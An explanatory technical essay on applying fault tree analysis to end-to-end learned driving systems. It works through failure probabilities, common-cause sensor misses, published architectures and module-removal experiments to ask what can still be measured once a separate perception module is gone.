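# Fault tree analysis of end-to-end learned driving systems that have no separate perception component

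## How fault trees use a separate perception module

Fault tree analysis traces how failures of a system's parts can lead to a particular harmful outcome, and estimates how likely that outcome is. The analyst starts with the outcome, identifies what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause until reaching failures whose likelihood someone can estimate. In automated driving, one of these has usually been a failure of the perception module, the software that turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A separate planner uses that list to choose a path.

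Some companies, including Tesla and Wayve, now build end-to-end learned driving systems, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Such a system may have no object list in which to count mistakes, so the fault tree loses one of its main inputs. The obvious substitute is statistics on the whole system. Whether those statistics must replace analysis by component depends partly on how useful the component analysis was, which engineers can judge by studying cars that still have a perception module.

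### Events, gates and cut sets

At the head of the tree stands the top event, the harmful outcome under study. For a driving system a suitable one is a collision that the system should have avoided. At the bottom are the basic events, failures to which the analyst gives a probability or a rate and which the tree does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate only if all of them do. For two independent inputs with probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$, the formulas are

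$$P_{\text{OR}} = 1-(1-P_A)(1-P_B) \qquad P_{\text{AND}} = P_A \times P_B$$

When the probabilities are small, the OR formula gives nearly the same result as adding them. For two inputs of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 0.001999 and addition gives 0.002. The sum is never too low, even if the inputs depend on each other, but the AND product can be far too low. If two failures of 1 in 1,000 always happen together, the probability of both is 1 in 1,000, while multiplication gives one in a million. If an analyst knows nothing about the dependence, the only safe estimate is the smaller of the two input probabilities.

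A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, and a cut set with a single member is a single point of failure. Listing the cut sets shows where a design has little redundancy, even without failure probabilities. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, as when road spray covers both a camera and a radar. An accurate tree shows the shared cause as a separate basic event that bypasses the AND gate, which makes it a single point of failure.

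Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote the classic reference, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis after an early calculation showed a very low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, and returned to it only after the Challenger accident of 1986, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). The 2002 handbook also points out that combinations of frequent, nearly harmless events often reduce safety more than rare, dramatic ones. This applies to perception, where a detector may lose an object for a single frame many times a day without consequence.

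*Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025) presents a complete fault tree for a modular car. Its top event is a collision, and it has 29 basic events: five sensor failures, 14 perception failures (including failure to detect an object, misclassification and loss of a track), three decision-making failures, three motion control failures and four external events, such as weather. The five sensor failures meet at an AND gate, so the sensors count as lost only if all five fail. Six of the perception failures form three pairs, and the remaining 18 basic events are single points of failure.

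In the paper's main result, perception contributes 46 of 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. (One passage gives 40.06, but only 46.06 fits the total.) Dai and Kantarci fixed the total in advance and assigned the individual rates at random to fit it, so the figure should not be reused in another tree. The eight single-point perception failures add up to exactly 46.06, and all 18 single-point failures have similar rates, so perception's share mostly reflects how many boxes the perception branch contains. The tree's structure still fairly represents what a modular architecture lets an analyst write down, but the rates have to come from another source.

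For a learned component, "somewhere else" usually means testing, and often testing in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a component has an unknown failure probability $p$ and gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 3/n$$

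The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. The result is the rule of three: if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use it for side effects that a trial did not detect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, recommends it for samples above 30. The paper also raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were. For a car, the equivalent concern is whether the trials resembled the roads it will drive on.

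### What a defined output makes measurable

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains how three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) fit together. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, whether random hardware faults or systematic design errors. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings of the design or its performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 complements both with guidance for components that contain AI.

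ISO 21448 covers cases such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian against low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns an insufficiency in the system into hazardous behaviour. Most perception errors are of this kind, and parts catalogues don't list failure rates for them.

With a separate perception module, the analyst can define a failure, because the module outputs a list of objects that can be compared with what was on the road. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) contrast perception, where error is defined against ground truth, with prediction and planning, which have no ground truth. A good prediction reflects the range of things that other road users might do. A tester can only judge a plan by its quality or by its distance from some desired policy, so poor plans can't be counted the way missed pedestrians can.

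The defined output also lets a team measure the miss rate without running the planner, by feeding labelled recordings through the module. The team can then set requirements for the module alone. For a module that decides whether the car is inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive), Abbaspour and colleagues ask for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. That rate would be terrible for collisions but may be good enough for an intermediate error, and someone still has to analyse how the module's error rate affects the collision rate.

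The boundary also lets a team test the planner separately by feeding it recorded or simulated object lists. The team can run far more encounters this way than any fleet would meet on the road. The lists need realistic flaws, such as objects that appear late or flicker, because a planner that behaves well on perfect lists may still brake too late on imperfect ones. Neither the perception branch nor the planner branch of the tree would cover that failure.

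### From a collision target to an error rate

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) works through an argument of this kind for a deliberately simple automated braking function. The car travels at constant speed along a straight single-lane road on which stationary objects occasionally appear. Its perception module estimates the distance to the nearest object at a fixed frequency. When an estimate falls below a threshold $c$, the car brakes as hard as the surface allows until it stops. Stopping takes a distance $b$, which is shorter than $c$. The module has time for $k$ estimates while the car's distance to the object is between $c$ and $b$, and the car hits the object only if all of them are too long.

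The module judges each frame separately, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so an object that fools it once may well fool it again. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore refuse to multiply the $k$ error probabilities together. They assume the worst possible dependence, under which the probability of missing the object altogether is only as small as the smallest of the $k$ probabilities:

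$$P(\text{collision with an object}) \le \min_{j=1,\dots,k} P(\text{estimate } j \text{ exceeds } c)$$

The expected number of collisions is the probability that the perception module misses an object times the expected number of objects. Road statistics bound the number of objects, and tests of the module bound the miss probability. In the paper's example, there is less than one object per 100 km and the module misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of collisions is less than one per 100,000 km.

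If the bound on objects fails with probability at most $\alpha_1$ and the bound on misses fails with probability at most $\alpha_2$, both hold with confidence at least $1-(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, whether or not the two studies are independent.

The split reduces the driving needed to demonstrate a stricter target of one collision per million kilometres with 90% confidence. If both true rates are half of what the argument has to prove, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that 15,922 perception samples and 26,498 km of road data give each study an 80% chance of success. A direct test of the car would need about 2.3 million km without a collision. A bound on distance errors can also be reused in the argument for adaptive cruise control, and the figures on obstacles can be reused for any function that obstacles endanger.

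The example leaves a lot out, and the paper makes no claim to realism. It treats unnecessary braking as harmless, for instance, although this can endanger drivers behind. The paper also notes that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare black-box systems for a rare coincidence of bad conditions. This was only a passing remark in 2020, but it describes something close to the central problem for an end-to-end system.

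Real perception modules track objects over time, so harm usually comes from a run of errors rather than a single bad frame. Czarnecki and Kuwajima designed their MoSAFE method to analyse such runs. It produces a fault tree whose nodes are patterns of error over time, and the analyst works backwards through the tree from a hazardous vehicle behaviour to the internal errors that could cause it.

One example is a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second. It should brake gently, at 1 metre per second squared, but can brake at up to 8. The hazard is an interruption of braking. In a kinematic model, interruptions totalling less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a crash, because harder braking afterwards makes up for them. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, the crash may fall into the most severe injury class. When time is divided into steps of a tenth of a second, a collision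 requires at least 19 interrupted steps out of 150.

The next step is to find what could make the planner stop braking for that long. In this design, the planner does not brake at any step where the tracker has lost the vehicle ahead, so the pattern of steps without braking matches the pattern of tracking losses. The tracker, which receives its input from a neural-network detector, bridges short gaps and never adds a miss of its own, so a collision requires at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames. The probability of 19 or more misses is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a collision from this cause. The bound is conservative because some runs of 19 misses would be harmless. The method uses it as the safety requirement on the detector.

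The backward reasoning stops at the detector, because nobody can write down which images make a neural network miss a car, and from there the method relies on testing. The analyst divides the expected driving conditions into classes, estimates the rate of the error pattern in each class, multiplies each rate by how often the class occurs, and adds the results. ISO 21448 calls for identifying the triggering conditions themselves. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary, since a rate for each class is enough for a statistical argument. They seem to be right for fault trees, provided the classes cover the conditions the car will meet.

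They also checked the calculation on a complete driving stack in a high-fidelity simulator, where they intercepted the messages between detector and tracker and deleted the vehicle ahead from consecutive frames. With the self-driving car's parameters, the model predicted that 16 missed frames or fewer would be safe. None of the 100 runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, but 17% of the runs with 24 did, as did all of the runs with 27. The model's prediction was conservative mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it failed to detect the obstacle.

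Czarnecki and Kuwajima based the requirement on the simulated threshold, so the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames must stay below a limit. This is less cautious than it looks, because by the rule of three, 100 runs without a collision show only that the collision probability at 23 misses is below about 3%. An analyst who wanted a proper upper bound would keep the model's figure of 16 misses.

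The experiment relied on having a message to intercept. A person could trace the braking back to the detector because the planner and the tracker were conventional software that a person could model. If a neural network replaced the planner, a person could not trace the braking back past it, even if the system kept its perception module.

### A distribution in place of a single rate

A detector's miss rate in clear daylight may have little to do with its rate in sleet, so a single probability for the basic event "the detector misses a pedestrian" describes neither. In the conference slides *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), Noah Carlson of Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of autonomous systems, holds that single failure probabilities suit hardware but not software or machine learning.

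In Carlson's scheme, each basic event gets a histogram of the times between a component's violations of its requirement. The analyst marks these violations in logs from simulation and from real driving. The computer then draws a failure value from each histogram, passes the values up through the gates, and records the result at the top. Repeating this many times (Monte Carlo sampling) produces a histogram for the top event. To compare simulated with real results, Carlson uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The engineers use large values to decide which part of the simulator to investigate first.

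Carlson acknowledges that the result is only as good as the tree, that the tree may omit triggering conditions nobody has thought of, and that there is no agreed divergence below which a simulator counts as good enough. Another limit arises if the computer draws the camera's value and the radar's value independently. The average at the AND gate is then the product of the two averages, exactly as with single numbers, and the histogram shows how much the rates vary but not that they may rise together. To capture this dependence, the analyst would have to draw both values from the same stretch of driving.

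### A modular car with a fixed budget

In an invented example, a car has 0.01 critical pedestrian encounters an hour, where "critical" means that the car must act correctly to avoid a collision. It may cause at most one such collision in 10 million hours. The car has 100,000 critical encounters in that time, so it may fail in at most 1 in 100,000.

This car has a camera, a radar, a planner and the usual hardware. Its perception module reports a pedestrian if either sensor detects one, so perception fails only when both sensors miss the pedestrian for long enough to make the collision unavoidable. The tree is an OR gate with three inputs: planner failure, hardware failure, and an AND gate joining the two sensor misses.

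| Basic event | Probability per encounter | Failure-free test encounters needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Radar misses the pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Planner fails although perception is correct | 5 in a million | 600,000 |
| Hardware fails | 1 in 10 million | none (reliability data for the parts) |

If the sensors fail independently, both miss in 1 of every million encounters. The total is then 1 + 5 + 0.1 = 6.1 failures per million encounters, which is within the budget of 10 and corresponds to about one collision every 16 million hours.

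The test numbers follow from the rule of three. A determined company could run the sensor tests, since 3,000 encounters can come from a mixture of recordings and staged crossings on a test track. The planner's 600,000 encounters would take 60 million hours of ordinary driving, which is impractical. But because the planner is separate from the perception module, it can be tested on object lists, using a computing cluster instead of road driving.

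Even if the sensors are independent, each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. In the worst case these chances add up, so the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Using independent data sets raises this minimum only to 85.7%. For 95% confidence in all three together, an analyst can require about 98.3% for each, which increases the tests to about 4,100 encounters per sensor and 820,000 for the planner.

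A component also has to be much better than its target to pass. A camera that actually misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 encounters without a miss. One that is twice as good still fails the test more than three times out of four. This is why Vaicenavicius and colleagues, who allow for some failures during the test, use five-figure sample sizes for a similar target.

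### When camera and radar miss the same pedestrian

If 5% of each sensor's misses have a common cause, the shared misses occur in 5% of 1 in 1,000 encounters, or 50 in a million. They bypass the AND gate and add directly to the total, where they alone are five times the whole budget. With the planner, the hardware and the remaining independent misses included, the car has about 56 failures in a million encounters, or one collision in roughly 1.8 million hours compared with a target of one in 10 million.

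The shared fraction must stay below about 0.4%, which means that of every 250 pedestrians the camera misses, the radar may miss at most one for the same reason. The planner and the hardware account for 5.1 of the 10 failures allowed in a million, which leaves 4.9 for the two sensors together. Independent double misses take up about 1 of those. Dividing the remaining 3.9 in a million by the miss rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.39%.

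There are physical reasons to hope that different sensors fail differently. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that light determines a camera's signal but should not change a lidar's, and that the remaining noise in the two should be at most very weakly related once the atmospheric conditions and scene layout are given. That condition matters a great deal, because bad weather can impair both sensors at once. Suppose that 1 encounter in 100 takes place in heavy spray, that each sensor misses 8% of pedestrians there and 2 in 10,000 elsewhere, and that the two fail independently within each kind of weather. Each sensor has an overall miss rate of about 1 in 1,000, as in the table, yet both miss together in 64 encounters in a million, even though no shared part has failed.

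Vaicenavicius and colleagues avoid assuming that errors in successive frames are independent, and the same caution would have an even larger effect here. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability that both sensors miss could be as high as the probability that either one does, 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the budget. The researchers assume independence only when arguing that a system is *unsafe*, since a system that would cause too many collisions even with independent errors can be ruled out. The tree for the modular car uses the same assumption to argue that a system is safe, which can make the design look safer than it is.

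The modular calculation is therefore fragile even with a separate perception module. Its result depends on the shared fraction, which the two sensor tests were not designed to measure. Measuring it directly would mean running camera and radar together and showing a joint miss rate below 4.9 in a million. By the rule of three, this takes about 612,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 61 million hours of ordinary driving. Object lists can't replace that driving because the sensors themselves are being tested. For the complete car, which has a budget of 10 in a million, the same rule gives 300,000 encounters.

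## Finding which parts of a learned driving system can be measured

An analyst of an end-to-end system first has to find out whether it contains anything like the modular car's object list and, if so, whether the car's path depends on it. The answers differ between companies because "end-to-end" covers at least three architectures.

### Three architectures

A monolithic end-to-end system is a single network with no defined internal interfaces. In the usual first stage of training, a computer compares the network's driving output with what a human driver did, works out how much each internal weight contributed to the difference, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe a common second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wide safety margins and few interventions, often in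 simulation. In both stages, the training signal starts at the driving output and runs back to the layers that process the pixels. The network may learn to represent pedestrians because this helps with driving, but nobody has specified where or in what form.

A modular end-to-end system keeps named parts, such as perception and planning, but trains them jointly. The parts typically exchange arrays of learned numbers instead of an object list. A common choice is a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the car's surroundings from above in which every cell holds numbers that the network has learned to compute. Training then has two signals. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as

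$$L = L_{\text{perception}} + \beta L_{\text{planning}}$$

The perception term measures errors in tasks with human-supplied labels, such as finding vehicles. The planning term measures errors in the path, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Training signals from both terms can reach the perception part, so training can change the grid to improve driving as well as object detection.

For a fault tree, how the parts of such a system are connected matters more than what they are called. UniAD, a research system from 2023, connects its parts largely in series. Tracking and mapping feed the forecasts of what other road users will do, and these forecasts feed the planner. In ParaDrive, another research system, the planner and the object detector both work from the grid, and neither uses the other's output. Switching off that detector after training would not change how the car drives.

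Compound designs keep the jointly trained network but also use readable outputs and explicit rules to determine the vehicle's path. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes the one at General Motors (GM). Shared encoders turn the sensor data into embeddings, which are arrays of learned numbers, and decoders turn these into object tracks and a map that people can read. The trajectory generator receives the embeddings as well as the tracks and map. Guardrails then enforce physics, drivable space and safety margins on the path it generates. Training on the path also updates the shared encoders, and the readable outputs help to score paths during training, for example by penalising collisions.

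Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach GM's trajectory generator through both the pedestrian's track and the embeddings. If the track disappears, the embeddings may still carry enough information for the car to brake. The generator can also produce a bad path even when the track is correct.

### What five companies have disclosed

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's system as the closest to a monolithic one. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced everything between camera input and vehicle actuation, including thousands of lines of hand-written code, with one neural network. Version 13 used higher-resolution video and ran at about 36 cycles a second. Version 14 is roughly 30 times the size of version 12, takes in sound as well as video, and keeps a compressed record of several seconds of driving. According to unconfirmed reports, it may consist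 of several specialised sub-networks with a learned switch between them.

The car's screen shows nearby vehicles, the road layout and the intended path. Nebot and Berrio Perez do not establish whether the path depends on the objects shown. An analyst with no other information would have to treat the system as monolithic.

Wayve's AI Driver is harder to classify. It produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths, according to *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. It is unclear from the report whether the map is a readable intermediate output that constrains the path, which would make the design modular or compound, or a by-product. Even customers may find it hard to tell. Nissan plans to sell a van with the system, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls the system "difficult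 to peer into".

Bosch has openly chosen a structured design. Its mobility technology chief, Mathias Pillin, told a conference in Vienna that cars need "a structured architecture in the middle", with blocks for perception, fusion and planning that engineers can train separately or end to end. *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, in the newsletter junkoyoshidaparis, reports that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during training, and that Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable they are. This is a serious gap, because a block named "perception" may pass on numbers that nobody can check.

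Waymo combines end-to-end learning with conventional rules and maps, and told Reuters that end-to-end models alone "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Its researchers have published a paper on an end-to-end model called EMMA, but when junkoyoshidaparis asked whether the robotaxis use it, a spokesperson did not answer directly. Of the five, GM has disclosed the most about how the parts of its system are connected, but Agarwal's article does not include measurements of how strongly the path depends on either the tracks or the embeddings.

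### Why developers gave up the object list

The developers' first argument is that an object list discards information. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives the example of a driver who sees a ball on the road and slows down because a child could be running after it. A modular planner can do the same only if the perception engineers thought to include balls among the objects the module detects. The survey also points out that detectors learn to find all objects equally well, wherever they are, although a few objects matter far more to the driving.

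Errors also compound from one module to the next. A small mistake in a cyclist's position becomes a larger one in the forecast of where the cyclist will be in three seconds, and the planner acts on that forecast. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors among the weaknesses of modular systems, along with information bottlenecks, hand-made filters and modules whose separate training goals don't together produce good driving.

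Wayve stresses rare situations when it argues for end-to-end learning. The thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), which recounts the company's early work, criticizes modular design for assuming that engineers can list every relevant feature and driving situation in advance. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something unexpected happens. Companies also have a commercial motive. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, notes that they save the cost of people to label objects and programmers to connect the modules.

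Critics mainly complain that faults are hard to locate. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told junkoyoshidaparis that finding where something went wrong becomes "just short of impossible", and that a large network has more opportunity to learn shortcuts, which are patterns that coincide with the right action in the training data but aren't a reason for it. GM makes a similar point in favour of its own design. Agarwal writes that a pure end-to-end system lacks the component boundaries that make testing and debugging systematic, and that structured outputs make it easier to trace a failure to its source.

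A car without an object list may have fewer collisions than a car with one, but its maker may know less about what causes the ones that remain. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, declined to call either approach safer. But a fault tree is built from the causes of a failure, so it is harder to build when faults are hard to locate, even if the car drives better.

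### Four tests for a basic event

Some internal quantities in these systems are easy to measure. A quantity can replace the perception module in the fault tree, as a basic event, if it passes four tests.

- Someone can define its failure. "The detector reports no pedestrian although one is standing at the kerb" is a definition. "Cell 4,711 of the grid holds the wrong numbers" is not, because nobody knows what the right numbers would be.
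- Someone can check it against ground truth, such as labelled recordings or a test track where the position of every dummy is known.
- The analyst knows its effect on the driving output. This includes how often the car fails when the quantity is wrong and how often it fails when the quantity is right.
- Its meaning survives retraining. A failure rate from March is no use in June if the same output then stands for something else or feeds a different part of the network.

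The modular car's object list passes all four. The table applies them to what an analyst might find in an end-to-end system.

| Internal quantity | Failure can be defined | Ground truth exists | Effect on driving is known | Meaning survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen object display | Yes | Yes | No, unless the maker discloses the wiring | The labels do |
| Auxiliary detection output | Yes | Yes | No direct effect if the planner does not receive it | The labels do |
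| Jointly trained perception block | Yes, if it outputs objects | Yes, if it outputs objects | In part, through removal experiments | The labels do, but the planner's use of them may change |
| Raw internal representation | No | No | In part, through removal experiments | No |

Outsiders can see an on-screen display, so a tester can film it and count the pedestrians it leaves out. The maker has to establish how that count relates to the car's path. Developers add an auxiliary detection output mainly to help training, as in the ParaDrive layout. Errors in this output give some indication of the quality of the grid that the planner also uses. They don't cause collisions themselves, so no gate in the fault tree takes them as input.

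A jointly trained perception block is the closest equivalent to the old perception module. Its object types keep their meaning as long as the developers use the same labels. However, the planner may receive learned numbers alongside the objects, and each round of training can shift its reliance from one to the other. Unlike the display, the raw internal representation certainly affects the driving, but there is no correct value to compare it with. Two training runs can produce equally good driving systems whose internal grids show no similarity when compared number by number.

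### Whether the planner uses what engineers can read

A readable output and the planned path can disagree because the training formula adds their errors but has no term for agreement between them. If the detector and the planner are separate branches that use the same grid as input, the screen can show a pedestrian while the planned path runs through that spot, or the car can brake for someone who never appears on the screen. *MAP* (2025) notes that most end-to-end models use their map outputs only for post-processing and otherwise treat the map module as a training aid, and that developers rarely check whether the intermediate outputs are correct.

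*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a study by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, shows how far perception quality and driving quality can diverge. The team built a system on the ParaDrive layout, trained the part that produces the grid, and then froze it while they trained different planners. One planner received all 10,000 cells of the grid, and another received a version without the cells at the far left and right, compressed into 375 blocks.

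Holtz and colleagues then had the planners drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. This was a closed-loop test, in which the system's decisions move the car and so affect the situations it faces next. The driving score, which rewards completing the route and deducts for violations, rose from 66.86 with the full grid to 82.62 with the compressed one. In an open-loop test, which only compares planned paths with those of an expert driver, the average error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. Compressing the grid further, to 240 blocks, lowered the driving score to 66.44.

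The grid came from the same frozen encoder, so no score for how well it represents objects could have predicted these differences. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised landmarks in the training data. They also looked at that planner's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each cell enters its calculation. In one case the weights were high on a traffic light, but the car still ran the red light. Analysts should therefore be careful about using attention maps as evidence of what a planner uses.

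In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called TransFuser with and without perception labels. They scored both versions on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded real scenes in which other road users do not react to the car. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, lane keeping, progress and similar measures. TransFuser scored 83.6 with the labels and 82.6 without. A different planner, trained without perception labels but with guidance from a large pre-trained vision model, scored 92.3, higher than any of the recent methods in the comparison.

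The same study also has evidence that perception and driving often improve together, probably because both depend on the quality of the shared representation. When Zhang and colleagues gave TransFuser guidance from a pre-trained vision model, a standard measure of how well it maps its surroundings rose from 36.4 to 39.1 and its driving score rose from 83.6 to 89.0. Guidance from a model with random weights lowered both, to 30.7 and 82.0. A perception score is therefore useful to developers comparing designs, but a fault tree needs the probability of a collision given a particular miss, which a correlation between average scores doesn't provide.

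### Removing parts and watching the path

A more direct approach is to delete something inside the system and see whether the driving changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, a published planner that represents each detected object as a separate set of numbers. Without changing the network, they set one object's numbers to zero, reran only the planning part, and measured how far the planned path moved. They repeated this for 4,016 objects in 81 frames of real driving. They used a rule based on position, speed and type to separate the objects that could physically matter to the car from those that could not.

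Deleting a relevant object moved the path 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a detection output in a fault tree. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame moved the path by 0.048 on the study's relative scale, about the same as the average relevant object, at 0.046. This is somewhat unfair to SparseDrive, because it compares the largest of several dozen values with an average. It still means that a detector error about a parked car well outside the lane could sometimes affect the path as much as an error about the car in front.

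Guo and colleagues measured changes in a planned path, so they can't tell how many of these changes would have ended in a collision. Their method also works by deleting the numbers that represent a detected object, so it can't be applied to a pedestrian the detector missed, which is the case that matters most in the running example.

In *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) removed whole modules and ran the car in closed loop, again on 220 routes in CARLA. Their simulator also accounts for computing time. If the system takes too long to process a frame, the car continues with its previous command. The main results for UniAD and a lighter system called VAD are as follows.

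| System and modules removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| UniAD, complete | 30.69 |
| UniAD without occupancy forecasts (which space others will fill) | 35.89 |
| UniAD without map segmentation | 32.24 |
| UniAD without motion forecasts | 28.81 |
| UniAD without occupancy and motion forecasts | 17.24 |
| VAD, complete | 31.92 |
| VAD without the map | 21.53 |
| VAD without motion forecasts | 19.65 |

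UniAD drives better without its occupancy forecasts. Ji and colleagues attribute this to a collision-avoidance step that runs only when the occupancy module detects a possible conflict. The step takes more than 150 milliseconds, so the system is slowest when something is in the way. A fault tree for UniAD would therefore need an event for late output, which perception scores don't measure. The average driving score can also hide failures. Without map segmentation, UniAD's overall score rose slightly even though it had more collisions, and over half of all its collisions were with fixed structures.

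Removing the motion forecasts lowers UniAD's score by about 2 points and removing the occupancy forecasts raises it by 5, but removing both lowers it by more than 13. Either module seems able to partly compensate for the loss of the other, much like two inputs to an AND gate. An analyst who removed modules one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. However, every removal also changes the system's speed, and a planner may do badly simply because it was trained with the input that is now missing.

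In designs like GM's, the planner receives both readable objects and learned numbers, and the learned numbers may matter more. The planner in *Perception in Plan* (2025) uses three kinds of input, and removing the bird's-eye-view grid hurt performance more than removing either of the others. If this holds for other designs, the input that most affects the path is also the one with no ground truth.

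Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, added a readable output and tested whether it made a difference. They froze a planner called Drive-JEPA and trained a separate vision-language model to write a fact sheet for each scene, with items such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the free distance. The model's estimate of the free distance was within 2 metres of the true value in about three out of four scenes, and it missed about a third of red lights in real images.

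Jain and colleagues first gave the facts to two learned components, one that re-ranked the planner's candidate paths and one that replaced its final layers. Neither detectably improved the driving. They then wrote explicit rules that discard any path contradicting a stated fact, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. The rules raised the NAVSIM score by 2.4 points on a hard set of scenes. To test whether the content of the facts was responsible, they also changed the path in the same frames without consulting the facts. The rules scored 2.0 points higher than this control, a difference that could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the difference was 3.6 points and was unlikely to be due to chance.

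The experiment suggests that a measurable quantity can be restored where a fixed rule connects a statement about the scene to the vehicle's path. An engineer can then trace each intervention to the statement behind it, and a wrong statement about a red light becomes an event with a definite effect. When a learned component receives the same statement, the engineer can't assume that the statement determines the path unless someone demonstrates it. GM's guardrails apply fixed rules where they act on decoded tracks, while its trajectory generator is a learned component.

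### A detection score in the running example

Suppose the maker of the running example's car replaces its perception module and planner with one network. The network has an auxiliary detection output, and tests show that this output misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The budget is still 1 failure in 100,000 critical encounters. If $m$ is the miss rate, $f_{\text{missed}}$ the probability that the car fails when the output has missed the pedestrian, and $f_{\text{detected}}$ the probability that it fails when the output is correct, then

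$$P(\text{failure}) = m\,f_{\text{missed}} + (1-m)\,f_{\text{detected}}$$

With $m$ at 1 in 1,000, nearly all encounters fall under the term for correct detection, so $f_{\text{detected}}$ must itself stay below about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300,000 encounters with correct detection output and no failure by the car. Testing the whole car with no knowledge of its internals takes the same number, so measuring the detection output, however precisely, does not shorten the test.

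In the modular car, the equivalent of $f_{\text{detected}}$ was the planner's failure rate, which engineers could easily measure by running the planner on invented object lists. Nobody can write a bird's-eye-view grid by hand, but a team can store the grids from real drives and rerun the planner on them, much as Guo and colleagues reran SparseDrive's planner. This tests the planner only on encounters that occurred in those drives.

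The other term is no easier to measure. Even if the car never failed after a correct detection, it could be allowed to fail in at most 1 in 100 encounters with a miss. Showing this takes 300 such encounters without a failure, or about 300,000 encounters in total at one miss in 1,000. Deleting pedestrians from the detection output would produce 300 misses in an afternoon, but it wouldn't reproduce the other effects of a real miss. If the planner doesn't receive the detection output, the deletion changes nothing and the car passes every time. When low sun causes a real miss, it has probably also damaged the grid that detection and planning share.

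## Drawing the tree for a system that is one network

The running example's car now consists of one network, the sensors that feed it, and the computer, brakes and steering that act on its output. Its maker still needs a fault tree with a collision at the top. The analyst can treat the network as a single basic event, split it into internal functions, or keep it whole and split the driving into situations.

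### The network as a single basic event

The simplest tree is an OR gate with two inputs, failure of the network and failure of the hardware. Events in a fault tree either happen or don't, but a network's path can be better or worse by degrees. The analyst therefore has to define network failure by its result. The network fails if, in a critical encounter with working hardware, its path leads to a collision that an acceptable path would have avoided. A tester can count such failures without looking inside the network.

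The tree can treat the network as a single basic event. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise developing a tree down to the level where failure data exist or far enough to capture the dependencies between systems, whichever is more detailed. For a monolithic network, failure data exist only for the whole. The tree still has to capture hardware dependencies, so a power supply shared by the cameras and the computer, for example, needs its own failure event.

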